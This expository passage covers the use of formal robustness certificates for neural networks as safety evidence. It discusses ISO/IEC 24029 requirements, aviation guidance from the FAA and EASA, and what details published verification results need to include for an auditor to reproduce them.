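A developer who wants to use certificates as safety evidence has to state what the system is for before running a verifier. In its 2023 standard, ISO/IEC requires a "domain", a set of possible inputs described by clearly defined attributes. For a camera, these might include lighting, distance and viewing angle, with limits on each in the robustness requirement. To prove that a network handles noisy inputs, the developer has to state a stability property. The verifier can then check whether the output is stable over a given range or find the largest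 range over which it is. One of the standard's examples, that every rotation of a car picture by up to 5° should still get the label "car", describes local transformational robustness without using the term.

The standard treats proofs and statistics as complementary. ISO/IEC (2025) circulated a draft of a companion part, ISO/IEC 24029-3, on statistical methods. The draft requires developers to specify in advance which disturbances a system should withstand and to justify the thresholds it has to meet. They must test disturbances separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations. The earlier example with brightness and contrast shows why combinations need their own tests.

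The draft also covers what happens after testing. If the network moves to hardware with different arithmetic, developers should check that it still meets its thresholds, taking into account changes in the order of calculations. During operation, they must regularly collect representative data and repeat the assessment, at intervals that depend on the risk. Laboratory certificates alone would therefore not be enough, because the camera's pictures may gradually change.

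Aviation already accepts mathematical proofs as evidence for conventional software. Kouvaros and Lomuscio cite DO-333/ED-216, the aviation supplement on formal methods, and expect that certifying autonomous systems will require similar evidence. They suggest using proofs of robustness in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Guidance for machine learning is newer. In 2024 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety assurance, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper on "level 1 and 2" machine learning, which covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* follows these recommendations by choosing a low-criticality task for its runway test, in which the pilot makes the final decision. The classifier's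 certified share of 1% for small rotations is therefore less alarming than it would be for an automatic landing system, where almost the whole safety argument would have to rest on other evidence.

In *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, part of the University of York's safety guidance, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson ask for auditable evidence that a model will meet its requirements on inputs outside its training data. The result should contain enough information for potential users to judge whether the model suits their application. For a certified share, developers should therefore publish how they chose the images, the range and its units, the rules for padding, interpolation and clipping, and separate counts of certificates, counterexamples and timeouts. They should also state the solver's tolerances and which software will run the network. Neither the 2018 paper nor the one by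 Batten and colleagues gives all these details, so an auditor could not repeat their tests from the papers alone.
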